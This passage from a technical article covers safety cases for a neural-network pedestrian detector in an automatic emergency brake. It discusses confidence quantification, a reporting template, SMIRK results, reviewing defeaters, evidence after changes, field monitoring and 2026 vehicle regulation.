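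Discounting mixes doubt about the evidence into the estimate of the failure rate, whereas Bloomfield and Littlewood keep the two separate. For example, a team might have 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 if the data are sound, and see a 2% chance that they are not, which gives a total confidence of about 93%. This is more informative for a release decision because a reader can see both the limit and the chance that the argument for it fails.

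### The dispute over numerical confidence

All these methods require someone to supply numbers such as the 2% chance of a gap in the list of pedestrians. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposals for quantifying confidence. They observed that supporters usually present an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. They also constructed cases where the methods gave implausible results, and concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

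The case for numbers is that a decision about risk needs them. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that nobody can assess risk properly without a quantitative assessment of confidence. An example with the pedestrian detector supports them. Suppose the team is 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 0.001, but the rate could be 0.1 if the argument is wrong. The expected miss rate is then as high as

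0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

This is six times the limit, and most of it comes from the 5% doubt. A safety case that states only the limit leaves out most of the risk. But the result depends on the team's estimates of the 5% and the 0.1, so the example shows why confidence matters without showing that anyone can measure it.

Some of the criticism concerns how the methods combine numbers, and better rules can address it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that follows how an argument divides its claims. The method uses Fréchet bounds, which hold for any dependence between the claims. They argue that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

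If a goal needs all of its supporting claims to hold, the Fréchet upper bound on the doubt in the goal is the sum of the doubts in the claims. Thirty claims with 1% doubt each therefore guarantee only 70% confidence in the goal. Assuming the claims are independent would raise this only to 74%, so the low figure comes mainly from the number of claims. To reach 95%, the team would have to cut the average doubt per claim to less than 0.17%. Few people judging a labelling guideline can tell 0.17% doubt from 1%.

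If two lines of argument could each establish the goal alone, the joint doubt is at most the smaller of their individual doubts. In the earlier example, this upper bound is 5%, compared with a joint doubt of 0.5% for independent lines and 2.2% with the shared assumption. Without information about dependence, the weaker line adds nothing to the guaranteed confidence. A team that wants credit for diversity has to supply that information, for example by listing the recordings, labellers, tools and people that each line relies on.

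Neither side has shown how well such figures predict the safety of real systems. A direct test would need many safety cases with stated confidence and known outcomes, and wrong claims about rare accidents can take years to discover. Without such a test, the figures are more useful for comparing options within one safety case than for deciding whether to release a system. In the example with the shared list, the team could be wrong about the 2% by a factor of two and still be right to check the list before strengthening the weaker line.

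### Assurance 2.0

A different approach is to look for specific reasons the argument might be wrong. In one method Herd and Burton describe, reviewers list the doubts about a claim and try to eliminate each one. If they eliminate three of five, they record 3/5. This does not mean the claim is 60% likely to be true, since the two remaining doubts could be trivial or fatal.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) develop this idea into a wider method in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They aim for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. They assess it from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, dialectical examination and residual risks.

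Logical soundness requires that the supporting claims imply the goal. In the example from Cheng and colleagues, a reviewer would reject the step until the claim about labels was added. Dialectical examination means that people argue against the case. For the pedestrian brake, a reviewer might object that the encounter test and the training data came from the same three cities. The team would have to refute the objection, change the argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk and explain why it is tolerable.

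The method includes probability as one of its perspectives, so it is not purely qualitative. The order of work matters more than whether the method is called qualitative or quantitative. When reviewers examine the logic before the probability estimates, a high figure cannot keep them from noticing a missing claim, and the estimates then apply to a coherent argument.

It is weak for neural networks because it requires the team to rule out every credible doubt. Nobody can do that for a detector in an open world, since there may always be a kind of pedestrian that nobody has thought of. The team has to treat the remaining doubt as a residual risk and estimate its size from indirect evidence, such as the surprises that still occur in test drives.

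## A template for reporting the network in the safety case

A release board can weigh only the weaknesses and doubts that somebody has written down, and it can rely on a test result only if it knows what the testers counted. No standard prescribes a form for reporting this information. The template below combines several published models: the pedestrian-detection contract of 2022, the argument structure by Schwalbe and colleagues, the documents that ISO/PAS 8800 requires, and SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake whose developers published the safety case for its network.

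| Part | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Function and safety contract | The network's task in the vehicle; its assumptions, guarantees and performance target; the vehicle requirement behind the target |
| Operational design domain and known limits | Conditions with measurable boundaries; people and situations that the guarantees exclude |
| Network, data and training records | Versions of weights, code and data; origin of any reused weights; rules for splitting and labelling the data; each use of the hold-out set |
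| Claims by insufficiency | Performance, reasoning and stability claims, with a separate entry for each critical slice |
| Evidence for each claim | Target, result, uncertainty and assumptions |
| Run-time safeguards | The share of misses each safeguard catches, its false alarms, the car's reaction, and any correct detections it discards |
| Residual insufficiencies | Each known weakness, where it occurs, how often, and who at the system level has received the report |
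| Open doubts | Reasons why the evidence could be wrong, what would settle them, and who is responsible |

The last two parts are easy to confuse. A residual insufficiency is a known weakness of the network, such as missing one in ten people who are more than half hidden. The team reports it to engineers who can protect those people by other means. An open doubt is about the argument, for example whether the people in the test are as hard to detect as those in real emergencies, and the team has to resolve it by collecting more evidence.

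### Joining the vehicle's safety case

The network's part of the safety case supports one claim in the vehicle's safety case, that the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in the encounters the contract covers. The vehicle's safety case combines this figure with the radar's miss rate to get a joint miss rate of 1 in 100,000, and then with the frequency of encounters to get 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, AMLAS does not fully explore how arguments about a learned component fit into a system-level safety case. A team using AMLAS therefore has to work out this connection itself.

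Each step from the network to the vehicle depends on an assumption about something the network's developers cannot control. They have to export each assumption by handing it to a person who can check it and keep it true.

| Exported assumption | Who must accept it | Consequence if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the automatic brake can prevent a collision in one encounter per 100 hours | Safety manager for the vehicle | At ten times that rate, the network may miss only 1 in 10,000 |
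| The radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the pedestrians the network misses | Lead engineer for sensor fusion | At 1 in 10, the network may again miss only 1 in 10,000 |
| The braking software acts on the first box it receives | Owner of the braking software | Waiting for three more images at 50 km/h adds 2.1 metres to the stopping distance |
| Another measure protects people who are more than half hidden | Owner of the braking function | Nobody has responsibility for them |
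| Production cars have the same camera, in the same position, as the test cars | Owner of the camera system | The test results may not apply |

To accept the assumption about the radar's figure, for instance, the lead engineer for sensor fusion has to supply evidence for it or say that there is none. Confirming receipt of a document is not enough. Until someone accepts an assumption, the team should list it under open doubts and treat the claim about the network as conditional on it.

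Named owners may be hard to find. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports that industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest liability, and the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That compromise was workable for a simulator, but a manufacturer needs to know whom to contact when an assumption turns out to be false.

Developers must also report the network's shortfalls to the team responsible for the surrounding system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists two findings to report: the network does not fully meet its requirements, or it meets them only for part of its input space. That team can then add a safeguard or renegotiate the requirement, for example by limiting operation to a certain density of fog.

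### A strong entry and a weak one

The table below shows two versions of an entry for partly hidden pedestrians at night, with a limit of 10⁻³ misses per encounter. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Strong entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At night, the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who are 10 to 50% hidden | The network reliably detects occluded pedestrians at night |
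| Definition of a miss | The network finds the pedestrian too late, or loses them for too long, for the car to stop | No matching box in an image |
| Target | At most two misses in 6,294 encounters, fixed before the test | Miss rate of 10⁻³ |
| Result | One miss in 6,294 encounters | 24 misses in 24,000 images |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.00075 | Not stated |
| Test data | A different person in every encounter; 14 cities absent from the training data; no access for the developers | Night images from the set used to choose among 12 versions of the network |
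| Labels | A second team compared every recording with thermal images and added four people the labellers had overlooked, including the one the network missed | Software labels without a manual check |
| Assumptions | People in ordinary encounters are as hard to detect as people in emergencies; the lens is clean | None stated |
| Residual insufficiencies | 38 misses among 400 people who were more than half hidden; only 41 encounters with wheelchair users, so their miss rate could be as high as 7% | None stated |
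| Acceptance at system level | The owner of the braking function will rely on the radar for people more than half hidden, but has not accepted the gap for wheelchair users | None |
| Open doubts | Reflections from parked vans may hide the same people from the radar; the sensor-fusion team will measure this | None stated |

The test in the weak entry may be too small to show whether the network is good enough. The entry may still look better than the strong one, because its miss rate equals the limit exactly and it lists no gaps. Suppose the 24,000 images come from 240 encounters of 100 images each, and all 24 misses are consecutive images of one man. In the earlier example at 50 km/h, the car could no longer stop after about 19 missed images, so the network failed in one encounter out of 240. With so few encounters, the team can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 2%,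 twenty times the limit.

The strong entry gives the board more to object to. For example, a member might refuse release until the team has recorded more wheelchair users. The entry also shows that the labellers had overlooked the only person the network missed. That should worry the team, because without the thermal images the test would have shown no misses.

Even this test provides almost no evidence about the radar. Supporting the radar's figure of 1 in 100 would take 299 people whom the network missed and the radar detected, but the network missed only one person in the test. The radar's figure must therefore remain an exported assumption with its own evidence.

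The entry should also give a reason for the limit. If half-hidden pedestrians at night make up 0.5% of all encounters, a team has to record more than 1.25 million ordinary encounters to find 6,294 of them. A limit of 1 in 100 for this slice would add at most 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall miss rate, or 5% of the overall limit, and 299 encounters without a miss would support it. This looser limit fits the error budget but permits ten times as many misses for the people it applies to, so whoever chooses it should have to justify it.

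Entries for the reasoning and stability claims can use the same fields, although their targets will often be less precise.

### Who fills in which part

Burton and colleagues, who also wrote the pedestrian-detection contract, proposed "evidence workstreams", in which specialists work together on the network's weaknesses instead of each writing a separate report. They define four roles. The method developer implements a measure against a weakness, specifies the data it needs and defines how to measure its effect. The data engineer creates and manages the data sets and estimates their coverage. The test engineer writes the test specification, and the safety engineer checks that the measure and the results are valid evidence for the safety case.

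In the template, the method developer would fill in the training records and describe the run-time safeguards. The data engineer would supply the data records and the coverage of the operational design domain. The test engineer would write the targets and test conditions and report the uncertainty of the results. The safety engineer would be responsible for the contract, the claims, the residual insufficiencies and the open doubts.

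A workstream starts from a catalogue of possible measures. For half-hidden pedestrians at night, the method developer and the safety engineer might prioritize retraining on images with artificial obstructions. The test engineer then designs a comparison of the network with and without this retraining, and the data engineer checks whether there are enough recordings to detect a difference. With only 100 suitable encounters, a drop from four misses to two could easily be chance. Discovering this before the retraining can save a lot of work. If the measure doesn't work, the team improves it, combines it with others or picks another from the catalogue.

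A weakness of this procedure is that the method developer runs the tests the test engineer specifies, so the person with the most to gain from a good result also produces it. For the final evidence, somebody else should run the test on the hold-out set. In SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not developed the network carried out the final verification.

None of the four roles has authority over the radar, the braking software or the vehicle's acceptable risk. The safety engineer can send the exported assumptions but cannot accept them on behalf of the system's engineers.

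### Requirements from above, evidence from below

One half of the 2020 paper by Schwalbe and colleagues breaks the safety requirement down into claims about performance, reasoning and stability, which the template uses as its own claims. The other half works upwards from the available evidence, and many of the template's records come from it.

The paper does not show how much evidence from the lower half each claim in the upper half needs, so the safety case has to show this. Otherwise, a team can present a tree of claims and a list of methods without showing that any method supports any claim. The template therefore puts the target, result and assumptions in the same entry as the claim.

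In the later thesis, Schwalbe also classifies methods by whether they improve a property of the network, prove it or reduce the risk from it. This label is worth adding to each piece of evidence. For example, training on foggy images may improve detection in fog, but it does not prove that the network works there, so a safety case also needs evidence of the result.

The 2020 paper leaves out redundancy and the timing of detections, so the contract and the exported assumptions have to cover both. In the strong entry, a detection counts as a miss if it comes too late for the car to stop.

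### Work products in ISO/PAS 8800

The standard uses the term "work products" for the documents and other results that a project must produce. ISO lists them in nine clauses, from safety management to confidence in software tools. One clause covers the assurance argument, including its context, categories of evidence and evaluation. Hawkins works through four technical phases for a traffic-sign detector, and the table shows where the work products from those phases fit in the template.

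| Phase | Work products | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the input space; safety requirements; known insufficiencies and where they occur | Contract; operational design domain; residual insufficiencies |
| Design | Architecture; development process; implemented component | Network and training records; run-time safeguards |
| Data | Data set life cycle; data requirements; evidence from each phase and from safety analyses | Data records |
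| Verification and validation | Verification report; integrated system; validation report | Evidence for each claim |

The detector has the same requirements as the stop-sign detector of Paterson and colleagues. The requirement to detect a sign in 95% of images comes from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of signs expected over that distance gives a permitted miss rate per sign. The system's designers then decide in how many images the network must detect a sign for the car to react safely.

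Hawkins also gives a reason for accepting each part of the data. The recordings, about 52,000 images with 43 types of sign, come from Germany, although the car will drive in Britain. They were made with a different camera model from the car's, but it has the same resolution and comparable performance. The recordings included too little heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic images. They also started from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck, which is why the template includes the origin of reused weights.

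A reviewer could still challenge several entries. The developers removed German signs that do not apply in Britain, but the example does not mention British signs missing from the German recordings. The requirement on false detections is that the network shall not detect an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow false detections in 98% of frames. The intended limit is presumably 1%.

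The evidence about fog does not match its claim either. The network is supposed to recognise stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. In the test, it keeps the required average precision up to a haze level of 0.5, but the example gives no result for drivers and does not convert 0.5 into metres of visibility. The example illustrates a single pass through the life cycle, which a real project would repeat. The template's separate fields for claim, target and result make such mismatches easier to see.

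### SMIRK

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS and published the code and data along with the safety case. The system brakes for pedestrians on a simulated country road, in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h. The road has no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The safety case was large even for this very limited operational design domain.

The radar first reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects objects that look too different from the training data. The table gives results for the final verification data.

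| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The project concluded that the complete component met all its requirements. The 2.3% in the last row meets the 3% limit given in the results, but it would violate the specification, which requires 99% of five-image sequences to contain no more than one miss. The first row also needs an explanation, because its percentages include images without a pedestrian, so even a network that found every pedestrian would score only about 96%.

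The limits have no connection to an acceptance criterion for the vehicle. The developers took the 93% limit from an example in AMLAS and modelled other limits on earlier research. Most of the limits apply to single images, and even the requirement on five-image sequences does not give a failure rate per encounter.

The anomaly detector shows why the template covers correct detections that a safeguard discards. It removed 307 of the 330 false boxes within 80 metres, but it also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The verification data contain only three simulated people, a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, and nearly all the additional misses were of the road worker. He is the only male pedestrian, and misses in that group rose from 54 to 2,600. The training data contained no road worker, so the anomaly detector probably rejected detections of him because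 he looked unfamiliar.

SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour lists occluded pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's poor results at close range. It does not list the road worker, whose 3.8% miss rate is below the general limit of 7%. He would belong under residual insufficiencies in the template, because road workers spend more time on the road than most pedestrians. Even with 208,884 images in the verification set, a detector that fails on one more kind of clothing could still pass.

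In SMIRK, "occluded" means that the pedestrian's bounding box touches the edge of the image. The network missed 16% of these pedestrians on its own and 22% with the anomaly detector. The simulation has no parked vans, so the result cannot support a claim about people who step out from behind one. Anyone who reuses evidence from another safety case should first compare how the two cases define their slices.

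SMIRK's architecture also requires a different exported assumption from the running example. Its radar has to detect a pedestrian before the network processes the image, so the radar cannot compensate for pedestrians the network misses. The safety case for the network therefore depends on the radar detecting every pedestrian, but the simulator gave all pedestrians the same radar signature.

In the system tests, SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, but it passed all 25 because the test required only that it start braking. In one of the two collisions, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at almost full speed. If the person ran at 3 metres per second and the car braked immediately at 8 metres per second squared, it would have slowed to between 3 and 4 metres per second before the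 collision. The paper does not explain the difference. If the target had been based on collision speed, the project would have had to investigate it.

### Reusable templates from 2026

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose templates for AI systems in general, especially generative ones, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring problems. Many safety cases do not define what counts as acceptable, many do not state how good their evidence has to be, and at most a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after release. They therefore require every template to state its thresholds or points of comparison, its quality criteria for evidence and the events that require a new assessment.

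For half-hidden pedestrians at night, the additional fields might look like this:

- Point of comparison: none, because the previous version of the network never met the limit.
- Quality of evidence: recordings less than two years old, a test that another team can repeat, and no involvement of the developers.
- Events that require a new assessment: a new camera, different headlamps, retraining, or sales in another country.

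The baseline for comparison needs particular care, because a network can be no worse than the previous version and still miss too many pedestrians. If the previous version missed 2 in 1,000, an equally good successor misses twice as many as the limit allows. Lee and colleagues criticise safety cases that use a baseline without stating how well its safety had been assured.

They also want authors to name the kind of reasoning behind each argument, which is useful for the pedestrian detector because each kind has different weaknesses. A statistical argument from 6,294 encounters depends on the sample, while an argument by analogy depends on how similar two systems are. In one of their examples, the argument is that a diagnostic tool is safe because it shares its model architecture, data checks and core safety features with a tool that hospitals have used for two years. The same reasoning would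 be weak for a retrained detector, because two networks of identical design can fail on different people.

Much of the rest addresses problems that the pedestrian detector has to a lesser degree. Developers of generative AI often have no correct answer to compare an output with, and a supplier may change the underlying model without telling them. The detector's testers have labels, though imperfect ones, and its weights stay fixed until the manufacturer installs an update. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a system that evaluates government tenders, so its value for perception still has to be tested on a real detector.

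## Reviewing the argument and keeping it valid after changes

Before release, someone who did not help build the network should read the completed template and look for errors. This assessor may work for the manufacturer, a testing organisation or an approval authority. The developers know the detector far better, so the assessor gains little by repeating their work. It is more useful to look for what Assurance 2.0 calls defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

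### Looking for defeaters

The claim in the template's strong entry is that the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who are 10 to 50% hidden at night. The assessor should read this claim before the results and write down what would make it false. It must be clear when night begins, whether somebody pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and whether the limits match the safety contract.

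A defeater of the claim is direct evidence that it is false. If the claim permits 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, one missed pedestrian does not refute it. Five misses in 1,000 new encounters would come very close to refuting it, because a network exactly at the limit has only a 0.4% chance of missing five or more.

A defeater of the evidence is a reason to think that the test result doesn't show what it appears to show. According to the entry, every encounter involves a different person, so the assessor might watch 50 randomly chosen recordings to check this. If six of them show the same employee in different jackets, that employee probably appears in about 12% of the test, which leaves roughly 5,500 independent encounters instead of 6,294. One miss in 5,500 still supports a limit of about 0.00086, so this defeater only weakens the evidence.

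A defeater can challenge the step from the evidence to the claim even when all the recordings and labels are correct. Pedestrians in ordinary encounters are often in view for several seconds, but in emergencies they may step out from behind a van, and the network may fail to detect them in time. Suppose the camera has less than a second to see the pedestrian in 20% of emergencies, and the network detects 1 in 50 of these pedestrians too late. That alone adds 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 to the miss rate in emergencies, which is four times the limit.

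Estimates like these help the assessor decide which doubts to accept. The repeated employee changes the result by about 0.0001, which a release board could reasonably accept. The board should not accept the doubt about sudden appearances until the team has staged such appearances on a test track. A doubt should stay open if nobody can estimate how much it matters.

The person who accepts a doubt needs authority over the risk. For the missing wheelchair recordings, this could be the vehicle's safety manager, but not a developer whose release date depends on the answer. The record should give the person's name, their reason for accepting the doubt and a date for reviewing it. The assessor should also compare the date of each target with the date of its test, since engineers sometimes draw up the argument after making the decisions it documents.

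### Six common faults

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides a bad slice | One overall figure, or percentages without counts | Misses and encounters for each slice |
| Test data are related to training data | The team divided the data by image, or all recordings come from the same streets | A small new test in another town |
| A heatmap serves as proof of reasoning | A few convincing pictures and no account of how the team chose them | The number of detections that disappear when testers remove the suspected cue |
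| A monitor has no error rate of its own | A catch rate without false alarms, or only an area under the ROC curve | Both error rates at the threshold used in the car |
| Several items of evidence share an assumption | The same data specification or labellers appear behind each item | A list of what each item depends on |
| A process record stands in for a result | Descriptions of reviews, training courses and guidelines | A measurement of the finished network |

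Simple arithmetic often shows how serious a fault could be. Dividing the overall miss rate by a slice's share of encounters gives the highest possible miss rate within that slice. If the overall rate is 0.07%, the network could be missing up to 14% of a slice that makes up 0.5% of encounters.

A new test for leakage can be small. If the network misses 1 in 1,000 people, 300 encounters in an unfamiliar town should produce 0.3 misses on average. Four or more misses would occur by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. The new town may be harder than the old ones, but then the original test did not represent the roads where the network will be used.

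The assessor can put a worse figure for the monitor into the error budget. In the earlier example, the budget allowed the network to miss almost 7 in 1,000 pedestrians if the monitor caught 90% of those misses. If the monitor catches only 60%, the limit falls to 2.3 in 1,000.

To find shared assumptions, the assessor can take the list of what each item of evidence depends on, cross out one source at a time, and see which evidence would remain if that source were unreliable. The assessor can easily recognise process records by asking whether the document would read the same if the network missed one pedestrian in ten, as a labelling guideline would.

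### Which evidence survives a change

A safety case describes one version of the network in one car, and both will change. For example, quantisation, a form of compression, changes the network by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster on the car's chip.

| Change | What survives | What the team must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Hazard analysis, error budget, contract, labelling rules, test recordings the developers have not seen | Test results, inspections and stability tests; the monitor's catch rate; the radar's miss rate on the network's misses |
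| Compression or quantisation | The same items, plus the data and training records as a history of the original network | The same results, plus the score threshold and computing time |
| New camera | Hazard analysis, error budget, list of attributes, labelling rules | Recordings and the results based on them; checks of image detail; tests with noise and lens dirt |
| Wider operational design domain | Results for the old conditions, if the network and camera stay the same | Hazard analysis, encounter rates, data specification and tests for the new conditions; the overall miss rate |

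The radar's entry under retraining is easy to overlook because the radar itself hasn't changed. Suppose the old network missed 100 people in 100,000 encounters. Ninety wore dark coats, and the radar detected all of them. The other ten stood beside vans, and the radar missed one. Retraining then removes 80 of the misses involving dark coats. The network now misses only 20 people, but both sensors still miss the same person, so the joint miss rate is still 1 in 100,000. The radar's miss rate on the network's misses has risen from 1% to 5%. A team that kept using 1% would report a joint rate of 2 in a million, which is five times too low.

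Test recordings can be reused after retraining only while they remain secret, and each use makes them weaker evidence. If five versions exactly at the limit each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 25%.

After quantisation, the team can run the old and new networks on the same recordings. The new miss rate cannot exceed the old one plus the rate at which the quantised network misses people the old one detected. The strong entry puts the old rate below 0.00075, which leaves 0.00025 for these new misses. Showing that their rate is below 0.00025 takes about 12,000 encounters without a new miss, and because both bounds could be wrong, the combined confidence may be only 90%. Repeating the test of 6,294 encounters on the new network needs fewer encounters. The comparison is still a good way to search for new weaknesses, because reviewers only have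 to look at recordings where the networks disagree.

A wider operational design domain can invalidate the contract itself. On country roads at 100 km/h, with the same braking and delay as before, the car needs about 62 metres to stop, more than the contract's 50 metres. At that distance, a person 50 cm tall is about 8 pixels high instead of 10, so the team also has to review the argument about image resolution.

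### Automated change-impact analysis

Software can do part of this work if the team stores the safety case as linked records. Each claim links to its evidence, and each piece of evidence links to the weights, recordings, camera and tools used to produce it. When an engineer changes one item, the software follows the links and marks everything that may need review. After retraining, it would mark the encounter test, then the claim about half-hidden pedestrians, then the joint miss rate in the vehicle's safety case. The software would mark the radar's figure only if someone had linked it to the network's weights.

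*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* proposes a structure that software could use. It divides the work into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment) and each phase into development steps. Engineers examine each step under six headings borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They enter claims and evidence in spreadsheets, and a toolchain can produce the diagrams from them.

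The paper contrasts this with the earlier templates in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which engineers have to apply and update by hand. Automatic drawing saves time after a change, but engineers still have to judge whether old evidence supports the new version. For a neural network, rerunning tests automatically probably saves more time, because retraining can alter the network's response to any image, whereas a change to one module of conventional software may leave most test results valid.

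### Signals from cars on the road

Some assumptions will turn out to be wrong only after the car is on sale, so the team should decide before release which observations would contradict which part of the argument.

| Signal from the field | What it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Drivers brake hard for people for whom the network produced no box | The performance claim |
| Ghost detections cluster below traffic lights | The reasoning claim |
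| Boxes around the same person flicker in fog | The stability claim |
| The automatic brake is the last resort more often than once in 100 hours | The encounter rate in the error budget |
| The monitor raises far more alarms than in testing | The claim that the test data represent the road |

One such observation is usually only a reason to investigate, since the claims permit some errors. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method for finding suitable signals. Engineers write down how events in operation could challenge each claim, what counter-evidence would support the challenge, and what measurement would reveal that evidence. The defeaters that a release board has accepted are a good place to start.

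UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold linked to a claim. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, while leading indicators give earlier warnings, such as an increase in uncertain detections.

Lagging indicators are slow even with a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and their brakes just meet the criterion of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, the brakes will fail to prevent an average of one collision across the fleet every 100 days. Three or more such collisions in the first 30 days would be strong evidence against the criterion, because the probability of this is only 0.4% if the brakes just meet it. But brakes ten times worse than the criterion still have a 5% chance of no such collisions in those 30 days. Showing with 95% confidence that the brakes meet the criterion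 takes about 300 days without one.

Leading indicators need their own validation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, summarises an October 2026 European Commission paper that tested two such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The area under the ROC curve for separating crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. These indicators measure how dangerous a situation is, so engineers still have to find out whether the network caused it.

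### Updating confidence at run time

Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic to update confidence in a claim while the system is running. Their example is a simulated car that detects motorway construction sites, using a YOLOv8 network to find traffic cones. In the test before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then increase the uncertainty because the test data may be flawed.

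During the simulation, the software checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The software combines this opinion with the claim's opinion, which slowly increases confidence. If there are violations, it also moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief.

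An illustration shows how strong this penalty can be. Suppose three of the ten frames are violations, which gives a disbelief of 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25, and the penalty moves the same share of the claim's belief. Without the extra uncertainty, the calculation is:

belief after adding the ten frames = 2,341 ÷ 2,452 ≈ 0.955

belief after the penalty = 0.955 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.716

Adding the frames alone hardly changes the belief, but the penalty removes a quarter of it. Recovery would take about 1,330 groups of ten frames without a violation, or 11 minutes at 20 images a second. Herd and Heinemann wanted a quick reaction to violations, so they chose a rule that departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. The 0.716 is therefore better used as an alarm level than as the probability that the claim is true.

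In the simulations, belief fell when the network missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another. It then recovered slowly. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it provided little evidence.

The published indicator would need changes before a manufacturer could use it for the pedestrian brake. A frame without cones counts as a success, so an empty road increases confidence in the detector. An hour of empty road at 20 images a second would add 72,000 successes and raise the belief from 0.956 to 0.9985. The threshold is also too lenient for the claim it is meant to check, because a network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation. A better indicator would count only encounters with people and use the contract's definition of a miss.

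The simulator also records the position of every cone, but a car on the road has no such record of the people around it to check the network's detections against. The car could compare the network's boxes with the radar's detections or the driver's braking, but this would not reveal a person whom the network, the radar and the driver all missed. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, which Herd and Heinemann want to change in future work.

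They suggest that fleet operators could restrict a function or add human oversight once disbelief has stayed above a limit for some time, so that the system does not keep switching back and forth. They also propose giving regulators periodic summaries of how field evidence affected each claim and how the operator responded.

### Who requires and judges the safety case

As of December 2026, the main new rules concern automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves for at least part of a journey. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that driver-assistance functions fall under separate rules. The new rules therefore do not cover the pedestrian brake, which assists a human driver, but they would cover the same detector as part of a self-driving car's system.

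UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum voted on the text in June, and UN News (2026) reported its adoption. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries under a different agreement, including the United States.

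Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority judges the safety case, and other countries recognise its approval. The UK representative explained during the negotiations that a provision on authorities' competence applies only to the authority granting approval. The review therefore depends heavily on how well that authority understands the argument.

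Requirements specific to learned components are still under discussion. An earlier UN draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists risks such as black-box behaviour, poor robustness and changes in the data. In October 2026, Japan proposed identifying the issues with end-to-end networks before considering amendments. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system covering data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, so that each model update would not need a new approval. The manufacturer's change-impact analysis would then become much more important. According to a UK paper, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provisions for assessing them, so the text does not yet specify how an authority should judge every part of a safety case.

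The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to provide documentation showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The rules also set out a safety management system for manufacturers.

In Great Britain, the Secretary of State will decide whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires that it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally". The government published draft safety principles for this decision on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). They include explainability (Lewis Silkin, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation, and CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government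 consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

The United States relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft global text, including its safety-case requirement. Countries that accept such a regulation are expected to start their own process for adopting all or part of it, but they can decline. In July 2026, NHTSA also opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case. Comments are due by 31 July 2027.

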